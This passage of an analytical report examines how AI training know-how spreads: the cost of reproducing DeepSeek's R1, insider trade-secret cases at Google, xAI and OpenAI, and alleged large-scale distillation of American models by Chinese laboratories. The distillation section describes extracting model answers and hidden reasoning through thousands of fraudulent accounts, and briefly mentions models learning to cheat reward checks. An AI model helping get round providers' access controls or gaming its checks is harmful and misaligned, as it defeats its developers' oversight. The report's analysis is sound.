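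The study did not reproduce R1, and a run of this size cannot produce a leading reasoning model. Although the method was well known and the budget was under ten dollars, the study still began with a pilot run for validation. The pilot cost $3.25, about 60 per cent as much as the full run.

### What the training bills leave out

DeepSeek's figure of $5.576 million for V3 covers 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this excludes earlier research and trial runs, so the figure does not support the conclusion, which many people drew from R1's success, that a leading model costs only a few million dollars. The number of hours is plausible for the final run alone. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to V3 and arrives at about 2.5 million chip-hours.

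The later version of the R1 paper adds the cost of turning V3 into a reasoning model:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The reasoning stage thus cost about a nineteenth as much as V3. Such a low cost does not seem unusual. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists a reinforcement learning stage for another Chinese model, MiniMax-M1, that took three weeks on 512 chips and cost $530,000. But the R1 table again leaves out preparation. DeepSeek first experimented on a model with 30 billion weights, using older A100 chips, and scaled up only after the results looked promising. DeepSeek does not give the cost of these experiments.

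*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the share of companies' R&D compute spending that went to final training runs for released models. The share was 9.6 per cent for OpenAI in 2024. It was 22.6 per cent for MiniMax and 12.3 per cent for Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public.

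The OpenAI figure is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, the total of about $5 billion comes from press reports of investor documents, which relied on projections for the last quarter. Epoch estimated the cost of the final runs itself, and its range for GPT-4.5 is 40,000 to 100,000 chips running for 90 to 165 days. OpenAI's spending on R&D compute has since grown to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the share spent on final runs may have changed.

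If DeepSeek's final run for V3 made up between 9.6 and 22.6 per cent of its R&D compute for the model, that compute cost between about $25 million and $58 million in total. This is only an illustration, because DeepSeek has not published the total, but it shows that the final run's $5.6 million is a misleading price for developing such a model from scratch. That figure is much closer to what a rival with the complete recipe would pay.

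### What a thief would save

Denain and Wu's count of spending outside final training runs includes failed experiments, generated training data, basic research and models that the company never releases, so a thief cannot avoid all of these costs.

A hypothetical developer spends $100 million on R&D compute: $10 million on the final training run, $60 million on experiments, $10 million on generating data and $20 million on unrelated models. A rival developing the same model on its own would need to pay for the first three, or $80 million.

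A strong rival that steals the recipe but not the data still has to pay for generating the data, validation experiments, and the final run. Meta's effort to copy GPT-3 gives an idea of what the experiments would cost. Its trials and earlier experiments cost about as much as its final run by Meta's own estimate, and about two and a half times as much by Cottier's. At those ratios, the rival's experiments would cost $10 million to $25 million.

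| | Independent development | With the stolen recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Final run | $10 million | $10 million |
| Generating data | $10 million | $10 million |
| Experiments | $60 million | $10–25 million |
| Total | $80 million | $30–45 million |

The rival saves $35 million to $50 million, or roughly half. If the thief also took the data, it would save another $10 million.

These figures assume that the full run works the first time. If each attempt had only a 20 per cent chance of success and a failed one cost as much as a successful one, the rival would need five attempts on average, and the extra $40 million would consume most or all of the saving. The rival may therefore end up spending as much as the original developer unless it can tell from a small experiment that a full run would fail.

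Even the developers of a training recipe still have to test its settings. In *Olmo 3*, Ai2's developers say that the theory of reinforcement learning for language models is still thin, so they have to run several experiments to find the right settings for each pretrained model. At an earlier stage of post-training, they tried four learning rates at once, each on 256 chips for 36 hours. Choosing that one setting, in a procedure they already knew, took about 37,000 chip-hours, a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for all of R1.

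Denain and Wu looked for signs that companies behind the leaders skip experiments. If they do, final runs should make up a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent without the final runs for its video models. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide margins of error.

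A large company would probably value a perfect recipe mainly for getting a competing model a few months earlier. If the $294,000 spent training R1 was a tenth of what DeepSeek spent on the reasoning stage, the recipe would have saved a competitor less than $3 million, which is little to a company with a research budget in the billions.

### Whether a hint is enough

The speed of these events suggests that a capable laboratory needs very little information to reproduce a reasoning model. OpenAI disclosed little more than the general type of training, and DeepSeek matched o1 in mathematics within four months. Google and Alibaba presented reasoning models before the end of 2024, and Moonshot AI published one in the same month as R1. Denain and Wu note that learning that something is possible can help a company focus its efforts. GRPO's one-line comparison is an example of the short but valuable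 insights that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe.

However, none of these laboratories started with only the hint. DeepSeek had published GRPO in early 2024, months before o1 appeared, and had already used it to train models in mathematics. It also had V3, whose pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already have much of the potential for reasoning, and that reinforcement learning brings it out. American companies have also alleged that DeepSeek trained on their models' outputs, which would have given it more than a hint.

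The ByteDance team was also well prepared. Five of its members had just written a paper on why PPO fails with long chains of thought, and others had helped develop the free training software the project used. Even so, their first attempt fell 17 points short. The published formula showed them where to look, but they still needed two months of expert work to make it perform well.

Public models also helped a good deal, because neither the ByteDance team nor the $5.44 study had to pay for pretraining. *Buy versus Build an LLM* puts the cost of training Olmo 3.1, which is the same size as Qwen2.5-32B, at about $2.75 million, more than nine times the disclosed cost of R1's reasoning stage. Free pretrained models thus give a rival one of the largest complementary assets it would otherwise have to pay for. They help less if a stolen method works only on a model stronger than any public one.

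As with the copies of GPT-3, the known cases are mostly successes. They support the view that a hint is enough to start a strong laboratory in the right direction, but not that it is enough for anyone. DeepSeek's unpublished settings also lost value quickly. In January 2025, they would have saved a competitor weeks of trial and error. By mid-March, anyone could download the ByteDance team's code and data and get a better score on the same model.

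## Insiders who took secrets from Google, xAI and OpenAI

The teams that reproduced GPT-3 and R1 worked from what the developers had published. Employees also have access to much that is unpublished, including design documents, source code and conversations. Three recent American cases concern such employees. Linwei Ding, the only one convicted, copied files at Google while he was setting up a company in China. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, accused former employees of taking secrets to OpenAI but lost in court. In October 2026 prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with hiding a recorder in a conference room. They have not publicly identified an intended recipient of the recordings, but Alfozan was reportedly in contact with a Saudi royal about a new AI venture.

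### Linwei Ding's files

Ding joined Google in 2019 as a software engineer and worked on software that helps graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most companies use for AI, run efficiently in Google's data centres. According to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential documents in May 2022 and continued for about a year. He copied their contents into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded these to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* gives the government's total as 1,255 documents with an estimated 14,000 pages.

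In June 2022 the head of Rongshu, an early-stage Chinese company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer for 100,000 yuan a month, then about $14,800, plus a bonus and shares. Ding later spent five months in China and helped Rongshu look for investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which proposed to develop a cluster management system, the software that distributes work among thousands of chips. That November Ding circulated a document in which Zhisuan claimed experience with Google's ten-thousand-chip platform and added, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it".

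Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told an investigator that he only wanted evidence of his own work, and he signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google found out about Zhisuan three weeks later. The FBI seized his devices on 6 January 2024, the day before his one-way flight to Beijing.

Two years later, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. On 20 August 2026 Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had said at a June hearing that Ding's actions in the autumn of 2023 did not show what Ding had intended that April. He let the theft convictions stand. In an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding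 loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, which Ding was still forming with a business partner when he copied the files.

On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

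### What Zhisuan could have done with them

The indictment lists seven categories of stolen material, which fall into three groups. The right-hand column of this table is a judgement about what a start-up would need, not a court finding.

| Stolen material | Categories | What a start-up would need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google's own AI chips, called tensor processing units, with their machines and software | 3 | Chip designers, a manufacturer of advanced chips and probably years of development |
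| A network card that moves data between machines, with its software | 2 | Chip designers and a manufacturer |
| Machines built around GPUs, and the software that connects the GPUs | 2 | GPUs, engineers who know such systems and a large cluster for testing |

Five of the seven categories concern Google's own chips and the related machines and software. Amazon and Microsoft, which also design their own chips, could have learned far more from this material than a new software company. Reuters notes that some of the blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over these two competitors.

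The GPU material suited Zhisuan better, because it concerned chips that anyone with enough money and the necessary export licences can buy, and Ding had worked on this kind of software for years. Testing it would still have been expensive. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, ten thousand chips cost $480,000 a day, or about $3.4 million a week. A small cluster is a poor substitute, because many faults appear only at scale. If chips failed as often as they did for BigScience, a cluster of ten thousand would lose four to seven a day, and the management software would have to move each failed chip's work to another.

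The indictment mentions other Zhisuan employees, but no chip designers or cluster. It also describes an agreement to give seven per cent of Zhisuan to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, in return for capital, but doesn't state the amount. MiraclePlus denies investing, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. Both accounts could be true if Ding signed the agreement but no money followed, perhaps because the FBI searched his home less than seven weeks later.

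It is unclear whether Zhisuan built anything. The Straits Times writes that the company developed a software platform for training AI models, but the indictment describes only a proposal. According to Mint, Ding's lawyers told the court before his sentencing that Zhisuan was defunct. The US State Department still imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three affiliates on 19 October, saying that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft or benefited from it. Intending to build a product could count as taking part, so the sanctions don't show that a product existed. China's commerce ministry rejected the sanctions and denied that the country's progress in AI was connected to stolen secrets.

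Judging by Ding's sentencing, the theft did not cause a large proven loss either. Prosecutors asked for nearly six years, on a basis that Ding's side called speculative (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*). NDTV Profit reports that the standard range for his sentence was only zero to six months. Federal guidelines recommend longer sentences for larger losses, so a range this low suggests that the court counted little or no loss. The judge also ordered Ding to pay about $189,000 in restitution, a tiny fraction of the cost of designing an AI chip.

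At the sentencing, the same judge called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". But his August ruling described it as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The two descriptions are compatible if Ding was more thorough in copying files than in planning what to do with them.

This suggests that Zhisuan could have used only a small part of what Ding took, but the case is a weak test because Google and the FBI stopped him about seven months after he founded the company. CXMT, which also had a stolen process according to prosecutors, needed up to seven years to reach mass production. Zhisuan might also have found partners with the resources it lacked. In a December 2023 internal memo, it planned to sell its services to government agencies and universities. The US Department of Justice's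 *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage and Theft of Confidential* adds that Ding intended to help two state-controlled entities develop an AI supercomputer and custom chips. If such a partner had supplied the chips, money and engineers, Zhisuan's own weakness would have mattered much less.

### xAI's suit against OpenAI

Unlike Zhisuan, OpenAI had trained leading models for years and owned or rented everything it needed to test a competitor's methods. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that eight former employees had taken confidential material, including source code for its chatbot Grok, when they left to join OpenAI. The dispute came to focus mostly on Xuechen Li, an engineer OpenAI had tried to recruit. xAI alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal account and revealed secrets in a presentation during his recruitment. Li denies wrongdoing,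 and xAI has sued him separately.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 but let xAI try again. In the ruling, quoted in Qazinform's *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*, she found that "notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI had alleged no facts showing that OpenAI encouraged the employees to steal, or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked there.

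xAI revised its complaint, and the judge dismissed it for good on 15 June. According to Reuters' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI*, she ruled that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed trade secrets in his presentation or that OpenAI had induced him to take any. She also found no sign that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have revealed something confidential, as The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports.

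Waymo, Google's sister company, got a different outcome when it sued Uber in an earlier case about self-driving cars. Uber had bought the start-up of Anthony Levandowski, a former Waymo engineer who had kept more than 14,000 Waymo files. The judge found in *Uber Waymo Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Northern District of California) that Uber probably knew about the files during the purchase, or should have known, and granted Waymo limited protection until the trial. xAI had no comparable facts about what OpenAI knew.

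A dismissal at this early stage means that xAI's claims, even if true, were not enough for a case against OpenAI. The court did not examine OpenAI's computers, so it did not establish that nothing from xAI reached them. It also did not decide how much xAI's code would have helped. OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the company "does not need or want anyone's trade secrets". They had an interest in saying so, but a leading laboratory does already know much of what a competitor's files contain, and code written for xAI's machines would need adapting. The most useful material would probably have been a few settings or the results of failed experiments, which OpenAI's researchers could have understood and tried within days.

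### Proving that somebody used a secret

If the suit had continued, xAI would have had to show that stolen material influenced OpenAI's models. Sarah Tishler of the law firm Beck Reed Riden explains that this is harder than in an ordinary case, where an outsider can often see the use. When the software company Autodesk sued a competitor, for example, the competitor's program had the same odd bugs as the original. A trained model offers nothing so easy to compare, because its weights result from all the data, code and settings together, and even the developers cannot trace most of its abilities to particular causes. Stolen training code does not appear in the weights at all. The evidence would be in internal records, such as experiment logs and earlier versions of the code, which a plaintiff can usually see only after a judge has let the case go ahead.

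Courts therefore rely on circumstantial evidence, including the speed of development. Tishler's main example is *WeRide v. Huang* (2019). WeRide, which develops self-driving cars, accused its former chief executive and head of hardware technology of copying its source code and founding a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after the former employee's last day at WeRide, AllRide demonstrated advanced driving, which WeRide's expert considered impossible without the code. AllRide had also put its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did. Most competitors put it on the bumper or the mirror, and the expert said the code was useful only with the radar on the roof in WeRide's position. The judge found this enough for a preliminary order against AllRide, though not for a final verdict.

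If the expert was right, people who already knew the code made it work at a new company within ten weeks. They took finished software for a product they had helped build, whereas much of Ding's material was designs for hardware that Zhisuan would have had to manufacture first.

Inferring from a company's success that it used stolen code works much better against a weak company than a strong one. Suppose a start-up has a 1 per cent chance of developing a certain ability in ten weeks on its own, and a 20 per cent chance with stolen code. Its success is twenty times as likely with the code as without it. A leading laboratory might have a 50 per cent chance on its own and an 80 per cent chance with the code. Its success is only 1.6 times as likely with the code, and so is very weak evidence that it used the code. Yet in this invented example the theft raises the laboratory's chance of success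 by 30 percentage points, and the start-up's by only 19.

The companies with the most absorptive capacity are thus the hardest to catch when they use stolen secrets. A lack of court judgments against leading laboratories is little evidence that they have not used them, and no evidence that they have, since a laboratory that never touched a competitor's files would have the same record.

Prosecutors who charge a person with stealing trade secrets do not have to show that a rival could exploit them. At Ding's trial, they had to prove that he took the secrets and intended to benefit someone other than Google, but not that anyone used them. This is one reason the two-week trial revealed so little about Zhisuan's technical progress.

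### The recorder at OpenAI

OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September 2026. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen, had hidden it there about two days earlier, wrapped in toilet paper. They also say security staff found another similar device in his bag on 5 October (National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings*). The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day.

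He is charged with illegally intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison, and the allegations remain unproven. The National's *OpenAI employee and Saudi suspect ‘came to the US with a dream’* (2026) quotes his lawyer, who stresses that prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or working as a foreign agent and calls the alleged conduct "wholly out of character". A detention hearing was due on 19 October.

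A Reuters report in The Indian Express describes regular contact between Alfozan and a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture in Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing, Alfozan had also used an internal AI tool to look up executives' visits to the country and find out which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. None of this shows that the royal knew about the recorder or was meant to receive anything from it. The authorities have not publicly established that the Saudi government was involved or that any information reached a foreign government.

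People in the room discussed research and technology, but also business opportunities and dealings with governments. Using these kinds of information takes very different levels of expertise. A listener who learned the lowest price OpenAI would accept in a negotiation could use it immediately without knowing anything about AI. A remark that a certain training method had failed would help only a group able to try the alternatives. Executives are also unlikely to discuss details such as the limit on each update, which DeepSeek set to 10 for R1, and a team can lose weeks without such a detail.

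Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI has found no sign that Alfozan improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. A product engineer there could still have seen a good deal through normal work. Five people familiar with OpenAI told Reuters that the company kept most of its code in one place, where anyone with access could study projects unrelated to their own job. OpenAI replied that this collection contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models, and that much of its most sensitive work is in separate, restricted collections.

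A new laboratory with plenty of money could buy or rent chips, subject to export rules, and start from an open-weight model such as Kimi K3. But it would still lack several things that established laboratories have built up over years:

- training code that its own staff have tested on its own machines
- a large collection of prepared data
- reliable ways to measure whether a change improved a model
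- records of earlier failures
- a group of people who have trained large models together

Recordings of executives would supply almost none of this. The Tsinghua group's four months of failed trial runs suggest that the new laboratory would need months of validation experiments even if it had a complete set of OpenAI's internal documents. It could shorten this period most by hiring people who had already done such work.

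### One hire or a whole team

Hiring is a lawful way to obtain tacit knowledge. Judge Lin ruled that asking candidates about their previous work does not amount to inducing them to reveal secrets. Engineers may take their general skills to a new employer, but not their former employer's documents or secrets. That boundary is hard to enforce for what people remember. A researcher who remembers that a method failed can avoid proposing it without anyone noticing.

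Ding may well have been more valuable to Rongshu than his files. The company wanted to make machine learning run faster on GPUs, and he had done related work at Google for three years. The salary it offered him was about $178,000 a year, far less than the cost of one day of testing on ten thousand chips. But his practical experience covered only part of what he copied. He could presumably explain and repair the GPU software, but the chip designs would have required colleagues with a different background. In Cohen and Levinthal's formula, θ is the share of knowledge that gets out and γ is the share the recipient can absorb. Ding could raise θ for all seven categories, but γ for only one or two.

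There seems to be no direct study of how many people it takes to move an AI training recipe from one company to another, but the size of past projects gives a rough idea. Cottier estimated a core team of 25 people for GPT-3 and 11 for Meta's copy, which suggests that even a small project needs more skills than one person has. CXMT also allegedly relied on more than one hire, since the former Samsung manager recruited other engineers for the process. The kind of laser Collins studied is much simpler, and contact with a few knowledgeable people could be enough to reproduce it.

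To see how the number of hires matters, suppose a training project needs ten kinds of know-how and a new company has none of them. If each person it hires brings three at random, each hire has a 70 per cent chance of lacking any given kind.

| People hired | Kinds of know-how still missing, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 |
| 2 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 2.4 |
| 8 | 0.6 |

A company that chose its recruits carefully would need fewer than eight, because it could avoid duplication. It might need more if some skills were rare or if several people had to share one task.

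A leading laboratory that already has nine of the ten kinds of knowledge can get the last one from a single well-chosen hire. BigScience gained a good deal in this way from the specialists behind its training software. A start-up with less experience probably needs a team.

A group that moves together from the same laboratory should settle in faster than the single recruits Cohen and Levinthal had in mind, because its members already know who is good at what and how to divide the work of diagnosing a failed training run. They would still have to get used to new machines and data, but they could start looking for faults in the first week.

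## Chinese laboratories and the outputs of American models

Unlike Ding's start-up, which apparently had no model or large cluster of its own, the Chinese companies that American developers accuse of copying their models already had strong teams and good models. The developers say these companies put questions to American models in bulk and trained their own models on the answers. Few people doubt that this technique, called distillation, works, but there is disagreement over how much of the companies' progress it explains.

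### Turning answers into training data

In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns from a "teacher" model's probabilities. At each point in a text, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to match them. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who worked on Olmo 3, explains that outsiders cannot do this with a commercial model, because its developer does not reveal the necessary information. They see only the text and train the student to predict it. Training lowers this loss:

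L = −[log p(y₁) + log p(y₂) + … + log p(yₙ)]

- y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the teacher's answer.
- p(y) is the probability the student gives to that token, after reading the question and the tokens before it.

A token to which the student gives a probability of 0.1 adds 2.3 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.5, the token adds only 0.7. The calculation is the same as in pretraining, so a team that can train models at all can do it. Most of the work is in preparing the data:

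1. Collect questions that cover what the student should learn.
2. Put them to the teacher and save the answers.
3. Remove wrong and useless answers, for instance by running the code they contain.
4. Train a pretrained model on the rest, a step called supervised fine-tuning.
5. Test the result on new questions and adjust the mixture.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes a small case from November 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples. They used these examples to further train Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen2.5-72B.

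Staff matter most in the first and third steps. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert says that finding good questions is often the hardest part, and that a typical set has on the order of a million. The teacher's reasoning is also important, because a bare answer to a mathematics problem, such as 19, teaches the student almost nothing about how to find it. American developers therefore hide much of their models' chain of thought, and the Chinese companies allegedly tried to extract it.

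Training a student model on good answers can make it worse, for reasons researchers do not fully understand. Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that the developers of leading public data sets have struggled to switch to stronger teachers. A rival has to experiment to find out which answers help its own model.

The rival's base model also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek trained several versions of Qwen2.5 on examples it had prepared with R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares their scores, in per cent:

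| Model | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (mathematics problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Student with 32 billion weights | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Student with 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Student with 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Student with 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

All four student models learned from the same teacher, but the largest scored two and a half times as high on AIME as the smallest. Their scores differed much less on the easier MATH problems. A rival with a weak base model can therefore copy simple skills quite well but difficult ones badly.

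Chips matter less for fine-tuning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, according to its technical report, and the whole project took 2.788 million chip-hours. At that rate, training V3 on 20 billion more tokens would take about 3,800 chip-hours, or $7,500 at $2 an hour. This estimate excludes the trial runs and the cost of the answers.

### The accusations

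Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges (each a request and its answer) with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic forbids this in its terms and does not offer Claude commercially in China.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports much larger numbers and covers seven Chinese companies. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) lists them as Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax, and gives the totals for DeepSeek and Zhipu.

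| Company | Exchanges alleged in February | Exchanges alleged in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Zhipu | | Over 3.4 million, June and July |

An empty cell means only that these sources give no figure. Most of the alleged campaigns sought examples of programming, tool use and long chains of reasoning. Anthropic also says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so the grades could serve as rewards in reinforcement learning.

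On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They say the Chinese government probably knew. They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

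OpenAI then accused Moonshot of distilling models on 30 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). In October, unnamed sources told the news site The Information that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and a new version of DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Indian Express, *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to train latest models*).

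These claims come from the companies' competitors, from a government in a trade dispute with China and from anonymous sources. Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, but according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), nobody has independently published server logs, account records or training data that would show that the campaigns took place.

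The advisory's dates also conflict with the models' release dates. It says DeepSeek used GPT-5, among other models, to train V3 and R1 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may mean later updates of V3 and R1, but August is still after the end date they give. They also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot used, though OpenAI published it for anyone to download.

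### China's denial

China's commerce ministry called the accusation baseless the next day. It described distillation as a common and neutral technique and accused Washington of double standards, saying that American companies also distil Chinese models (translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026). A foreign ministry spokesperson, quoted in AP's *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*, attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength".

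The ministry is right that American companies learn from Chinese models. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently but used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning. However, Moonshot publishes that model openly, while OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors. The comparison shows that training on another model's outputs is normal, but it doesn't refute the charge of using fraudulent accounts.

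Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation, according to IBTimes UK. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to AP about the advisory.

### How much data the exchanges contain

The agencies infer from the campaigns' scale and sophistication that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. The advisory gives no exact volumes, but Anthropic's numbers allow a rough check.

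Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax in the February figures. Epoch AI's estimate for MiniMax is lower, perhaps 100 billion. On Lambert's assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens.

| Data | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Examples used to distil R1 into smaller models | About 4 billion |
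| Olmo 3's fine-tuning set | 20 billion |
| Moonshot and MiniMax, February figures | 150–400 billion |
| Alibaba, May to July | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3's pretraining data | 14.8 trillion |

The alleged volumes are therefore very large for fine-tuning but well below what a company needs for pretraining. Lambert agrees that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. Small amounts can matter too. By Lambert's own assumption, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would contain 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, close to the amount that was enough to distil R1, though he dismisses them as barely a substantial experiment. He wrote this in February, before Anthropic reported 12.1 million DeepSeek exchanges in two weeks.

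However, the number of exchanges probably overstates the amount of training data. Companies discard many answers, and some exchanges never produced training examples. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude, presented the answers as Kimi's, and saved at least some of them. Alibaba also used Claude to help with its AI research, which is different from training on its answers. The total number of exchanges therefore doesn't show how much distillation contributed.

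### What distillation leaves to do

The main argument against the agencies' claim is that another model's answers cannot replace a model's own attempts, which it learns from during reinforcement learning. A researcher at the AI company Zyphra argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that the large gains now come from this stage of training, and that copied answers mainly give reinforcement learning a better starting point.

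A hypothetical example shows how much that starting point helps. R1's training compared 16 answers to each question. If a model has a 0.1 per cent chance of solving a hard question, all 16 attempts fail 98 per cent of the time, and the model learns nothing from them. If fine-tuning on a teacher's answers raises the chance to 5 per cent, at least one attempt succeeds 56 per cent of the time, and reinforcement learning can then raise the chance further.

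A company without a teacher model can let its own model try each question many more times and train it on the successes. A model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering correctly needs 1,000 attempts per success on average, while one with a 5 per cent chance needs only 20. By raising this chance, a teacher's answers save computing power, which American export controls have made scarce in China. But DeepSeek's R1-Zero had already shown that a model can learn to reason without a teacher's answers.

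The Zyphra researcher says the usual obstacles come later, when a company needs varied practice tasks, reliable ways to check answers and protection against models that learn to cheat the checks. Teacher models can help with some of this by writing tasks or grading answers. Lambert considers grading with a stronger model messy and thinks the leading American models are too expensive to use at the scale required.

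The companies' publications also suggest that they did substantial work of their own. DeepSeek invented GRPO, MiniMax has run reinforcement learning on hundreds of chips, and Moonshot gave Kimi K3 a new architecture, which Claude's answers would not have revealed. When American officials accused Moonshot of IP theft in July, AI researchers noted the lack of evidence, and some highlighted K3's technical innovations (Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

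A company can invent its own architecture and still take its training examples from elsewhere. In April 2025, Alibaba's researchers openly described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate and refine material for smaller Qwen models, according to Reuters. A company that obtained answers through fraudulent accounts would be unlikely to mention it in a technical report.

NSA, CISA and FBI say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came too late to influence K3. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable or more powerful related models. That case was apparently Zhipu's, since Infobae reports that Zhipu first targeted Fable and then gave up. The agencies may have other information, but they have not published it.

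Epoch AI takes a middle position. From models distilled from R1, Olmo 3 and OpenAI's smaller models, it estimates that distillation lets a company reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. The estimate is weak because the savings vary enormously between tests. Epoch AI also doubts that distillation can make up for the gap in spending on computing power, since Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together.

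The evidence supports the claim that several of these companies regularly used answers from American models in large amounts. It does not establish that distillation is the core of their strategy, since that depends on how good their models would have been without it. Officials of the two governments disagree about this, as do others. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

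### What would happen without the answers

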